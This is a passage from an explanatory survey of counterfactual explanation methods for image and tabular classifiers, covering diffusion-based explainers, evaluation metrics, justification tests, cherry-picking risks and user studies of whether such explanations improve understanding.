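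Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaced this inner loop with one calculation. The diffusion model already estimates the noise in the current picture, so their explainer, FastDiME, subtracts that estimate and rescales what remains. The result is roughly the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise, so it is blurry while there is still a lot of noise. FastDiME also restricts its changes to regions where this result differs clearly from the original. It does so only from halfway through, when the blur has mostly gone. Weng and colleagues object that ACE's final repainting ignores the classifier and can therefore undo the change of decision, whereas FastDiME applies its restriction during the search.

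They timed the methods on 1,000 CelebA faces with the same graphics card:

| Method | Growth with the number of denoising steps T | Time | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | T² | 12 h 10 min | 1,600 |
| ACE | T × number of search steps | 2 h 18 min | 13,100 |
| FastDiME without restricted regions | T | 36 min | 1,600 |
| FastDiME | T | 46 min | 1,600 |

The full version is about 16 times as fast as DiME. The twentyfold speed-up that the paper advertises is for the version without restricted regions.

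Newer explainers continue in this direction. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to decide which regions may change as denoising proceeds. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that changes spread into irrelevant regions early in denoising and that the picture can no longer change enough late in the process, so their method, *FiRe*, keeps the picture at one intermediate noise level throughout. The classifier receives a clean picture that a network predicts in a single step. Once FiRe selects a region, it stays editable in the noisy picture so that a half-finished change isn't lost, but a narrower selection determines what appears in the final picture. The strength of each push depends on how many steps have passed and how far the target probability is from its threshold. Halfway through the allowed steps, with the probability at half the threshold, the push has a quarter of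 its base strength. FiRe took 6.4 minutes for 1,000 faces, about a third of MaskDiME's time in the same comparison.

Such timings don't measure a limitation in how FiRe selects pixels. At each step, it takes the pixels with the strongest gradients, keeps only the largest connected patch, and enlarges it somewhat. This works well for features such as a mouth or a pacemaker. But if a classifier responds to a colour cast across the whole photograph, or to a hat and the background together, a single patch may show only part of the reason for its decision.

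Other recent explainers use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction from noise towards a picture at every point in between. If the routes are nearly straight, a few large steps are enough. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use this method, and *CLEAR* (2026) combines it with a latent space and tries to preserve the regions that should stay the same. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) again uses codes with separate concepts, but combines them with a diffusion model and is aimed at large general-purpose vision models.

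### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Weng and colleagues found that most of their method's failures came from the classifier. The search produces pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, and one of them flips the decision and stops the guidance before anything meaningful has changed. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that even a realistic picture, on the data manifold, can flip the decision too early because of a local quirk in the classifier's score.

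Suppose a score rises as hair gets darker, but with a ripple, so that s = x + 0.3 · sin(20x), where x is the change in darkness and the decision flips at s = 0.3. Without the ripple, the decision would flip at x = 0.3. The ripple lets the search succeed at x = 0.05, when the hair has hardly changed, but at x = 0.2 the score is back below zero. If the decision flipped at s = 1, the search would get stuck at the first peak, where s is about 0.38. The ripple can thus produce a misleading counterfactual or prevent the search from finding one.

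Bender and colleagues' Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) first trains a second classifier to imitate the original, a procedure known as distillation, but with a score that varies more smoothly. To achieve this, the training includes blends of two photographs, adversarially altered pictures and softened labels, and some of the copy's units respond gradually where those of an ordinary network have a sharp bend. The copy is essential to the search, at least in simple cases. When Bender and colleagues left it out on an artificial data set of grey squares, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%.

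The search then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, as in ACE, to filter out changes that would take the picture off the manifold. After every step, SCE restores the original pixels in regions that don't need to change. ACE does this only at the end, which may spoil a counterfactual that the search has already found. Restoring pixels at every step restricts the search to pictures with few changes. SCE also penalises the total change in pixel values.

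To get a second counterfactual, SCE blocks the directions the first one used, in both the latent space and the pixels. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the second has to keep it and removes the hat instead. DiCE searched for all its tabular counterfactuals together, whereas in SCE the first result limits the later ones, so the order matters. DiME and ACE get further counterfactuals by rerunning the search with different random noise, but this can find the same change twice.

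Each search ends as soon as the *original* classifier's score passes the threshold. The copy therefore only guides the search, and SCE doesn't report a flip that occurs in the copy alone. Finally, SCE groups the changes from across the data set by their direction in latent space and ranks the groups by the size of their average change. For a single photograph, it then shows first the kind of change that is largest on average across the data set.

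For K counterfactuals of one picture, with at most T search steps each, SCE needs up to K × T forward and backward passes through the diffusion model, plus up to K × T more forward passes for the resets. With two counterfactuals and 50 steps, that is at most 100 of each. K was one or two in the experiments, because few pictures allow more distinct changes. SCE often needs fewer steps than ACE because it has smoother gradients to follow and stops once the prediction flips, while ACE usually runs a fixed number of steps. But SCE has to train the copy first, which is only worthwhile if the user wants to explain many decisions.

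The smoothing also involves a choice, like choosing a distance for the loan applicant, because nothing in the classifier distinguishes quirks from real dependences. If the classifier responds strongly to a small detail that the copy failed to learn, SCE is unlikely to find it, although an auditor might want to know about it. The final check against the original classifier ensures that each counterfactual changes its decision, but not that the search considered everything the decision depends on.

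### Image quality and explanatory value

Bender and colleagues think that earlier work focused too much on making beautiful pictures with the smallest possible changes. They argue that an explanation, unlike an edited photograph, should reveal how the classifier works, so a poor picture that does this is more useful than a good one that doesn't. They add that the smallest change can be unhelpful. For example, if a face is already on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels are enough to flip the decision. A reader would learn more from a clear change to the mouth, even if it is larger than necessary.

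The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance, gives some support to this complaint. It compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that counterfactuals score well partly because most of their pixels are copied unchanged from the photographs they are compared with. An explainer that altered almost nothing would therefore score very well. They recommend comparing the counterfactuals with a separate set of photographs, which removes this advantage but still measures only how realistic the pictures are.

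They have a good reason to want realism, however. Suppose an explainer adds an object to a picture and distorts the area around it, and the classifier's decision flips. The object may have caused this, or the classifier may be reacting unpredictably to distortion unlike anything in its training data. The reader can't tell which, so an unrealistic counterfactual may fail to reveal the features the classifier uses, even if it looks clear.

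I think Bender and colleagues are right about what to optimise, as long as the images are realistic enough to rule out the second explanation. Beyond that point, a developer learns nothing more about a smile classifier from sharper skin or hair. How large the change should be depends on the reader. Jeanneret and colleagues imagine a client whose passport photograph a machine has rejected and who wants the smallest correction that will work. A developer looking for faults may prefer a stronger change than the decision requires. FastDiME provides this by continuing to raise the probability of the new class after crossing the decision boundary, while ACE aims only to cross it, so FastDiME's smiles tend to be broader.

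### What the generative model can hide

The restriction to realistic pictures causes its own problem when the generative model has learned the same correlations as the classifier. Suppose both were trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow and every husky on grass. To turn a wolf into a husky, the explainer tends to change the animal and the background together, because its generative model was not trained on the other combinations. If the search tries a husky in snow, the denoising may turn the snow into grass or the husky back into a wolf. The developer sees a realistic picture of a husky on grass and cannot tell whether the change of animal or the change of background altered the classification.

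More computing power would not solve this. If the generative model can produce only wolves in snow and huskies on grass, a classifier that looks only at the animal and one that looks only at the snow will agree on every image the model can produce. An explainer that sees only their decisions on these images can't distinguish the faulty classifier, which looks at the snow, from the sound one. Gradients and imperfections in the generated images may reveal some difference, but a generative model that follows its training data more closely will reveal less.

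Weng and colleagues mention this limitation for chest X-rays. Pacemakers are common in patients with heart disease, so an explainer meant to remove only the pacemaker might also make the heart look healthier. To reduce the risk, they trained the classifier that guides the removal only on X-rays of patients with the disease, among whom a pacemaker is no longer a sign of illness. They also confined the changes to a small region, which helps more when the spurious feature is compact, like a pacemaker, than when it is spread across the picture, like snow.

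Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) count the same behaviour as an advantage. Their method, described in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, lets users switch concepts on and off, and they recommend it partly because the pictures preserve correlations between features. This suits someone who wants to see a plausible alternative, as with the loan applicant whose savings rise with her salary. An auditor instead needs a picture in which the snow changes and the animal doesn't, even if no such photograph exists. The method also builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so it seems better suited to designing a new system than to examining one already in use.

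The most direct remedy is to train the generative model on different data from the classifier's. Rodríguez and colleagues allow this in DiVE, whose encoder and decoder don't have to be trained on the same photographs as the classifier. A generative model whose training data include wolves on grass could keep the animal and replace the snow. But somebody has to suspect the background, or at least collect photographs varied enough to include such combinations. A wolf on grass is also outside the classifier's training data, so if the decision flips, the developer still has to check whether the grass caused it or whether the classifier is unreliable on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

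## Checking that a counterfactual describes the model

A successful counterfactual shows that altering one input changed the model's decision. Readers usually draw a broader conclusion, such as that the classifier responds to hair colour. That conclusion can be wrong even if the altered image is realistic and the decision did change. Bender and colleagues, who built the explainer SCE, proposed five measures for testing counterfactuals. The flip rate comes first because the other four are calculated only on inputs whose decision the explainer changed.

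### Five measures

The flip rate is

FR = inputs whose decision changed / inputs attempted

An explainer that changes the classifier's decision for 150 of 200 photographs has a flip rate of 0.75. The other 50 have no explanation, and they may differ from the rest in important ways. For example, the classifier might rely on something in them that the explainer can't alter.

Some flips exploit accidents in the network's exact weights. To find them, the tester trains a copy of the model to give the same outputs as the original, starting from different random weights, and gives it the same counterfactuals. The non-adversarial rate is

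NA = flips that also occur in the copy / all flips

If 120 of the 150 flips carry over to the copy, the rate is 0.8. The copy should have learned the original's broad behaviour but not all its quirks, so a change that works on both probably involves something both respond to. But a counterfactual that relies on a quirk can still pass if the copy shares that quirk, and a correct one can fail if the copy missed a rare but real dependence.

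The copy has to imitate the model, not just perform the same task. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses a related "oracle score", which multiplies the probabilities that the explained model and an independently trained second model give to the new class. Suppose the explained model recognises wolves by the snow and the second model by the animal. A counterfactual that removes only the snow then gets a low oracle score, although it correctly reveals the fault. The oracle score is better suited to judging whether an input plausibly belongs to its new class.

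The dominant rate requires a test case in which the researchers know two features that compete to determine the decision, and know which of them usually wins. It is

DR = share of counterfactuals that change the dominant feature / share of cases in which that feature outweighs its competitor

If the background outweighs the foreground in 80% of pictures but changes in only 40% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 0.5, and a reader will underestimate the background's importance. Bender and colleagues treat higher values as better, but a value above 1 means the explainer changed the feature more often than the feature dominated, so 1 seems a better target. The measure also compares only totals, so an explainer could score 1 while changing the background in the wrong pictures.

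For sparsity, the tester needs a way of describing each picture by meaningful features. For faces, Bender and colleagues used a network that scores 40 attributes, including smiling and blond hair. If Δ is the list of differences between the original's scores and the counterfactual's,

Sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

where the average leaves out the largest change. Changes of 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give an average of 0.067 and a sparsity of 1 − 0.067/0.9 = 0.93. If the second change were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the sparsity would be only 0.67. The score doesn't depend on which feature changed, so an explainer that flipped every decision by adding a hat would do very well. A change to something missing from the list of features doesn't count at all.

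Diversity compares the differences Δ₁ and Δ₂ that two counterfactuals of the same picture produce:

Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If one counterfactual changes only the hat and the other only the bow tie, the diversity is 1. If the second changes both equally, it is 0.29, and if both change only the hat in the same direction, it is 0. Other papers use the same word for different quantities. DiCE's diversity term depends on the distances between counterfactuals, while Liedeker and colleagues measure how independent the changed features are within a single counterfactual. Diversity scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

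### SCE against three other explainers

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, which also search with a diffusion model, on six tasks. Two tasks used ordinary CelebA faces, with classifiers for smiling and for blond hair. For two more, they added a copyright tag that tended to appear on smiling faces. One of these tested a ResNet-18, the standard image network they used for most tasks, and the other tested a vision transformer, which has a different internal structure.

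The fifth task used artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background. The square's brightness determines the correct class, but the background's brightness correlates with it, and the classifier learned to rely on the background. The sixth task used microscope images of tissue from the Camelyon17 collection. Bender and colleagues chose the images so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

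On the faces with the tag, DiME flipped the ResNet-18's decision in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of these flips carried over to the copy. SCE flipped 94.0%, and all of them carried over. The two explainers look similar by flip rate alone. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempted pictures for which the explainer found a flip that the copy shares, which is 11% for DiME and 94% for SCE. The same calculation for all six tasks, from the published rates, gives these percentages:

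| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 |
| Blond hair | 41 | 59 | 39 | 89 |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 32 | 14 | 8 | 42 |
| Squares | 3 | 9 | 9 | 96 |
| Camelyon17 | 16 | 41 | 47 | 53 |

SCE comes first on five tasks and last on ordinary smiles, where it flipped only 81% of decisions and the other explainers flipped nearly all. On Camelyon17, all of its flips carried over, but it flipped only 53% of the decisions, the lowest rate of the four, which leaves nearly half of the tissue images unexplained. Bender and colleagues describe SCE's performance as fairly stable when a vision transformer replaces the ResNet-18. It stays ahead of the other explainers, but its figure drops from 94% to 42%.

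The results on the squares show why the flip rate has to be checked first. All of ACE's flips carried over to the copy, compared with 96.1% of SCE's, but ACE flipped only 3.4% of the decisions, so its perfect score gives almost no information about how the classifier treats the other 96.6%.

The dominant rate on the squares was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. Someone who looked only at DiME's counterfactuals would not have discovered that the classifier relied on the background. On Camelyon17, however, FastDiME and SCE were almost equal, at 64.5% and 64.8%. SCE and ACE had similar sparsity on several tasks, and SCE had the highest diversity on all six. On the faces with the tag, SCE's diversity was 31% for the ResNet-18 and 23% for the vision transformer, while none of the other explainers reached 2%.

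Bender and colleagues designed both the measures and SCE, the explainer that scores best on them. The non-adversarial rate is especially close to SCE's method. SCE searches with one distilled copy of the classifier, and the measure then checks the result with a second. If the classifier has a dependence that such copies tend to miss, SCE will rarely find it and will rarely lose points for missing it. Similarly, the diversity score compares directions of change, and SCE prevents its second counterfactual from repeating the direction of the first. DiME's failure to change the background is still a failure by any reasonable standard, but a comparison by researchers with no explainer of their own would be stronger evidence for SCE.

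They also removed SCE's components one at a time, on the squares only:

| Version | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 88.8% | 74.8% |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 61.7% | 6.5% |
| Without smoothing | 2% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 37% |
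| Without the diversity step | 98% | 89% | 90.5% | 94% | 7.4% |

The few flips that SCE finds without smoothing have perfect sparsity. Removing the diffusion model more than halves the non-adversarial rate, as expected if the diffusion model mainly filters out meaningless noise.

Removing the sparsity steps from SCE made the search change the large background less often, even though a preference for sparse changes might bias it towards features that cover few pixels. Bender and colleagues designed the squares partly to reveal this bias. Diversity also collapsed without these steps, probably because SCE uses the same pixel-restoring procedure to keep its second counterfactual from repeating the first.

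### Scores and readers' opinions

None of these measurements involves people reading the explanations. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods and found that only 21% had been tested on users. Only seven had been compared with another method in a user study. Keane and colleagues object that developers choose measures such as closeness by intuition. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms, but a counterfactual with that value makes no sense to a buyer. Sparsity has a similar problem, since people in the first studies that varied it directly preferred counterfactuals with two or three changed features to those with one.

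Liedeker and colleagues tested whether the usual measures for tabular data match people's opinions. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and predict heart disease. Each of 167 participants saw 12 of them, as tables with the changed features highlighted, and rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers compared the average of the five ratings with seven computed measures, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the oracle score.

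Only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings across all 85 counterfactuals, at 0.31. It divides the counterfactual's distance from the nearest training examples of other classes by its distance from those of its new class. The correlations for the other six measures were all between -0.1 and 0.1. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for the mushroom data set but more comprehensive explanations for the obesity data set. They found no clear pattern for the heart disease data set.

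Combining the measures hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of prediction model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average. The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a measure meant to replace human judgement should be strongly related to the ratings.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports similar evidence from a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, who preferred the counterfactual that closeness would have selected in only 63.81% of cases. These results are a good reason not to substitute closeness or sparsity for asking people. They are less of a problem for the non-adversarial and dominant rates, because participants who find an explanation satisfying usually cannot tell whether it describes the model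 correctly.

### Counterfactuals where the model has no data

A counterfactual can do well on the measures above even if it lies in a region where no training data supports the model's predictions. Suppose a bank's model consists of many decision trees and approves anyone who earns between £33,000 and £34,000 and has been in their job for 20 to 21 years. No past customer fits this description, and the model rejects everyone just outside these ranges. For an applicant who earns £33,500 and has been in her job for 19 years, the counterfactual is that one more year would have been enough. This explanation is correct and changes only one feature, but if she also gets a £1,000 raise in that year, the model will reject her again.

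*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual e is justified if a continuous path h connects it to a training example a that the model f classifies correctly, and f gives the same class all along the path. Formally, h(0) = a, h(1) = e, and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1. The applicant's counterfactual fails because every path from it to a real approved customer passes through values that the model classifies as refusals.

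A computer can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues approximate it by a chain of points with small gaps between them. They draw a ball around the original input that reaches the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, fill the ball with random points, and run the model on them. A clustering algorithm then links neighbouring points that the model puts in the other class. If a cluster contains that training example, all its points are justified. For the remaining clusters, the program searches further out, one shell at a time, to check whether they connect to a more distant example.

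They ran this test with random forests (which combine many decision trees) on four data sets, and with a second type of classifier on one of them. Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had an unjustified region nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the possible counterfactuals near an input were unjustified.

The explainers usually avoided regions of unjustified counterfactuals, even where these were common. Laugel and colleagues tested three explainers on inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals they returned were justified, and on Boston house prices 84% to 100%. The worst result was 63%, on measurements of iris flowers. That figure deserves less weight because the reported average share of unjustified counterfactuals in this small data set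 was only 0.05%, which is hard to reconcile with any flower reaching a quarter. LORE, which minimises the number of changed features rather than the distance, matched or beat the other two explainers on every data set. Laugel and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals further from the original are more likely to be in a justified region, which is another reason not to insist on the smallest change.

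A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. The records approved by the loan model that adds up income, time in the job and late payments form a single connected region, so every counterfactual for that model is justified, even one with an income of £10 million and 90 years in the job. The test also doesn't replace the non-adversarial rate, because early experiments by Laugel and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples pass the test. It requires training data, which an applicant doesn't have, and Laugel and colleagues developed it for data with few features, not for images.

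The right response to an unjustified counterfactual depends on the reader. Laugel and colleagues warn that an explanation of a diagnosis could mislead a doctor if the explanation has no basis in existing medical cases. A developer has found a place where the model's decisions lack evidence, and may want to collect data there or have the model abstain.

### Several true explanations of one decision

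Even if every counterfactual passes every check, someone still has to choose which to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual is a man with an income of €28,000 and everything else the same. Another is a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first suggests that the bank discriminates, and the second suggests that it wants stable employment.

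The bank can defend either choice. The counterfactual with the man changes two features and the other changes three, so the man is selected if the bank minimizes the number of changes. If the bank instead scales each feature to run from 0 to 1 and measures ordinary distance, the woman with the permanent job is slightly closer (1.025 against 1.044). A bank can therefore look at the candidates first and announce whichever rule gives the answer it prefers. It could also choose the algorithm, since in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ten algorithms gave widely varying explanations for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan conclude in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that explanations of this type give decision makers unchecked power.

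Leaving out gender is reasonable if the bank is only giving advice, but misleading if the bank presents the result as its reason for refusing her.

One common response is to show a varied set of counterfactuals, as DiCE does. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that developers whose explainers give a single "best" answer rarely justify how they weigh closeness, sparsity and other goals. A varied set reduces the need to guess what the reader wants. But their review also found many definitions of variety, some conflicting, so the bank still has some choice over what goes into the set.

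Hinns and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rule and everything else needed to reproduce the result, including the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and the computing budget. To test how much this would help an auditor, they simulated a provider who secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The provider ran a randomised version of DiCE on census data, with ten seeds for each person. If the provider claimed to select the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the program could see that the claim was false. A claim to select the counterfactual with the fewest changes was harder to disprove because many candidates tied. The auditor found no contradictions in the first ten cases, but found eight after checking 100.

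Checking average quality scores could not replace rerunning the program. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each on the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so an auditor who looked only at sparsity would have preferred it. Even a fully reproducible result shows only that the stated procedure leads to this explanation. The provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore want each sector, such as banking, to agree on a procedure in advance.

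Both remedies make more work for the reader. An applicant with five counterfactuals has to compare them, work out which changes she could make, and realise that "if you were a man" describes how the bank decides and isn't a suggestion. Keane and colleagues note that, in some studies, counterfactuals already took more mental effort than other explanations. The random seeds mean nothing to her. It would be more sensible for the bank to send her one or two counterfactuals she can act on, with a sentence about how it chose them, and to give the full set and procedure to an auditor. The bank may resist even that, since every extra counterfactual reveals more about a model it wants to keep secret.

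Manipulation is a more serious possibility than selective reporting. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can make its counterfactual explanations misleading, so that a biased model appears fair. An outside auditor therefore shouldn't clear a model based on its counterfactuals alone, even if she computed them herself. She has found a problem if changing only an applicant's gender changes the decision, but if she finds no such case, she still needs to compare the model's actual decisions and errors across groups. She needs access to the model in use and its records to do this, and she should choose the cases herself.

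### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few decisions flip | The search gets stuck, or the decisions are hard to change | Smooth the search or use an exact method, and report the unexplained cases |
| Flips don't carry over to a copy | The search exploits quirks of one network | Filter out noise and smooth the search, then test on a new copy |
| The dominant feature rarely changes | The explainer favours other features | Test it on data with a known dominant feature, and try another explainer |
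| Many features change at once | Weak sparsity controls, or features that the generative model has learned to change together | Restore unneeded changes during the search, or train the generative model on more varied data |
| Repeated searches give the same change | The explainer relies on random restarts for variety | Block changes that it has already used |
| No path leads to a correctly classified training example | The model is improvising where it has no data | Don't offer the result as advice, and collect data in that region |
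| Valid counterfactuals suggest different reasons | Several changes are each enough to flip the decision | Fix the selection rule in advance and give auditors the full set |

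## Testing whether people understand the model better

A counterfactual can describe the model correctly without helping the reader understand how the model treats other inputs. Researchers test for this insight by asking participants to predict the model's decisions on new inputs and to identify the features those decisions depend on. They can check both answers against the model. Asking whether the explanation was clear or helpful only measures how informed participants feel.

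People can predict most of a model's decisions without understanding it if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose that a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow, and that 90 of 100 test pictures show a wolf in snow or a husky on grass. A participant who knows nothing about the classifier and names the animal in each picture will predict those 90 decisions correctly. Only the other ten pictures, which show wolves without snow or huskies in snow, distinguish her from someone who has noticed that the classifier uses the snow. Similarly, a participant asked which features the model uses can include all the relevant ones by naming every feature, so the score has to penalise wrong answers.

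Explanations can make people much more confident that they can predict a model's behavior while barely improving their predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's own explanations of its earlier answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

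### The Alien Zoo

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced an online game for testing counterfactual explanations. The player keeps a pack of aliens and feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree determines how the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, the player sees her last two choices. Some versions also show a counterfactual for each, meaning a choice that would have worked better. Players have no experience of feeding aliens, so earlier knowledge can't affect the results.

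Kuhl and colleagues ran two experiments with 45 participants each, comparing players who saw counterfactuals with players who saw only their own choices. In the first, more leaves of plant 2 (up to five) helped only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. A random choice meets both conditions 2/7 × 3/7 of the time, or about 12%. Players without explanations learned so little that the researchers dropped the condition on plant 5 for the second experiment, where a random choice meets the remaining condition 29% of the time. Kuhl and colleagues report that counterfactuals improved players' performance and their opinion of the feedback.

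But a larger pack is weak evidence of insight, because each counterfactual contains a better menu that a player can copy in the next round without working out why it is better. The game has no final rounds without new feedback. Afterwards, players answer questions about which plants mattered, which is closer to a test of understanding.

In a related study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), one group saw the closest counterfactuals and the other saw only counterfactuals that occurred in the training data, which the researchers treated as more plausible. They recruited 100 people and kept 74 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave the same answers throughout. They had expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the group shown the closest ones had larger packs. The difference was significant only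 in the last two of the 12 rounds, and not overall (p = 0.112).

That late difference may depend on a few players. In this version, the pack could double each round, so finding the best diet one round earlier could double the final score. For the experiments with 45 participants, Kuhl and colleagues limited each round's gain or loss to ten aliens, because a few very successful players could otherwise dominate the results.

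The other measures do not show an advantage for the closest counterfactuals. When players said which of the five plants were relevant, the group with the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 correctly on average and the other group 3.21. Guessing would give 2.5. The groups did not differ significantly, but only the second did significantly better than guessing on this question. They rated the feedback almost equally helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

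Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes are easier to understand, and that a near miss may motivate players to improve. They also point out that newcomers to an alien world don't know which menus are usual there. Doctors know what is usual in patients, so the result is a poor reason to give doctors implausible counterfactuals.

### Predicting advice about alcohol and insulin

Warren, Byrne and Keane tested prediction more directly, with a simulated app that gives advice about drinking and driving. Participants first saw some of the app's decisions and then predicted its decisions for new cases (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*). In the first phase, one group saw counterfactual explanations, one saw causal explanations, which name a reason for the decision, and one saw no explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in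 *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give the accuracies from Warren and colleagues' 2024 paper as 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with no explanation. They caution that a higher average in their list of human results does not imply a statistically significant difference. Even if the whole gap is real, people who saw counterfactuals predicted about five more cases in 100 correctly than people who saw no explanations.

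Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) obtained a less favourable result with a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. They compared explanations based on examples with contrastive rules, which say what would have led to different advice and which both Kuhl's and Delaney's groups count as counterfactual. As Delaney and colleagues report, neither kind made participants better at predicting test cases than participants without explanations, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. But the contrastive rules did help them identify the features the app used, according to Kuhl and colleagues, and made the system seem easier to understand. How well participants thought they understood it did not correlate with any objective measure of their performance. (In an experiment on trust, Röber and colleagues also found no improvement in predicting the model.)

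The two tests of insight can therefore give different results within one study. Someone who knows that an app uses alcohol as a feature can name it, but to predict the app's advice they also need to know how much alcohol makes a difference and what else can offset it. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature may only need to know whether the model uses it.

Researchers disagree about the outcome of one of the earliest studies, in which Lim and colleagues (2009) tested four kinds of explanation, labelled "what if", "why not", "how to" and "why". Keane and colleagues write that all four improved performance. Kuhl and colleagues write that people who saw the "what if" explanations performed no differently from people who saw none. Kuhl's group attributes its own better results partly to its use of a game, in which players have a goal and act on the feedback, whereas Lim and colleagues separated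 learning from testing. But that separation also prevents participants from scoring well by copying the explanation.

The evidence for images is even weaker. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by Goyal and colleagues in which 26 people learned to classify birds. Their accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactuals that highlighted the decisive region, 74.3% with non-counterfactual highlighting, and 71.1% with no explanation, but these differences were not statistically significant at the usual level. Delaney and colleagues estimate that more than 100 participants were needed. In another experiment, Akula and colleagues divided 20 experts among ten conditions, so the result for each explainer came from two people who saw five test images each.

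Cai and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1,150 people, who drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, showing people other drawings of the object they had meant improved their reported understanding, but showing them drawings from other classes as counterfactuals did not. Some participants saw drawings from three other classes at once, which may have confused them.

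### Why satisfaction can rise without better prediction

The loan model illustrates one likely reason. It rejected an applicant with an income of £40,000, two years in her job and two late payments, but would have approved her with an income of £88,000 or ten years in the job. Both counterfactuals are true and easy to remember, and someone who asked what would have changed the decision has good reason to be satisfied with them.

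Suppose a researcher asks the same reader to predict the model's decision for a new applicant who earns £70,000, has been in her job for six years and has two late payments. She has neither £88,000 nor ten years, so the reader will probably predict a refusal. The model approves her, because her z is 0.3 and approval requires only 0. The reader could have worked this out. An extra £48,000 or an extra eight years closed the same gap, so one year is worth £6,000. The new applicant earns £18,000 less than £88,000, but her four extra years are worth £24,000. Few people would do this calculation unless they were asked for a prediction, which a questionnaire about helpfulness doesn't require.

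Even a reader who does the calculation learns nothing about the effect of late payments, because both counterfactuals leave their number at two. This model's decision boundary is a plane in three dimensions. Determining it takes three suitable points, but the two counterfactuals supply only two. A neural network's boundary can curve, so a few points near one applicant may reveal little about the boundary elsewhere.

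The mental effort that counterfactuals take may also contribute. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by Lucic and colleagues in which people were less accurate at changing inputs to alter the output than at predicting the output from given inputs. Asking readers for a prediction and then correcting it might help, because a wrong guess would show them what they had missed. But it would also make the session longer, and a bank customer who has been refused may not want to be tested on the decision.

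### The explanations people make and prefer

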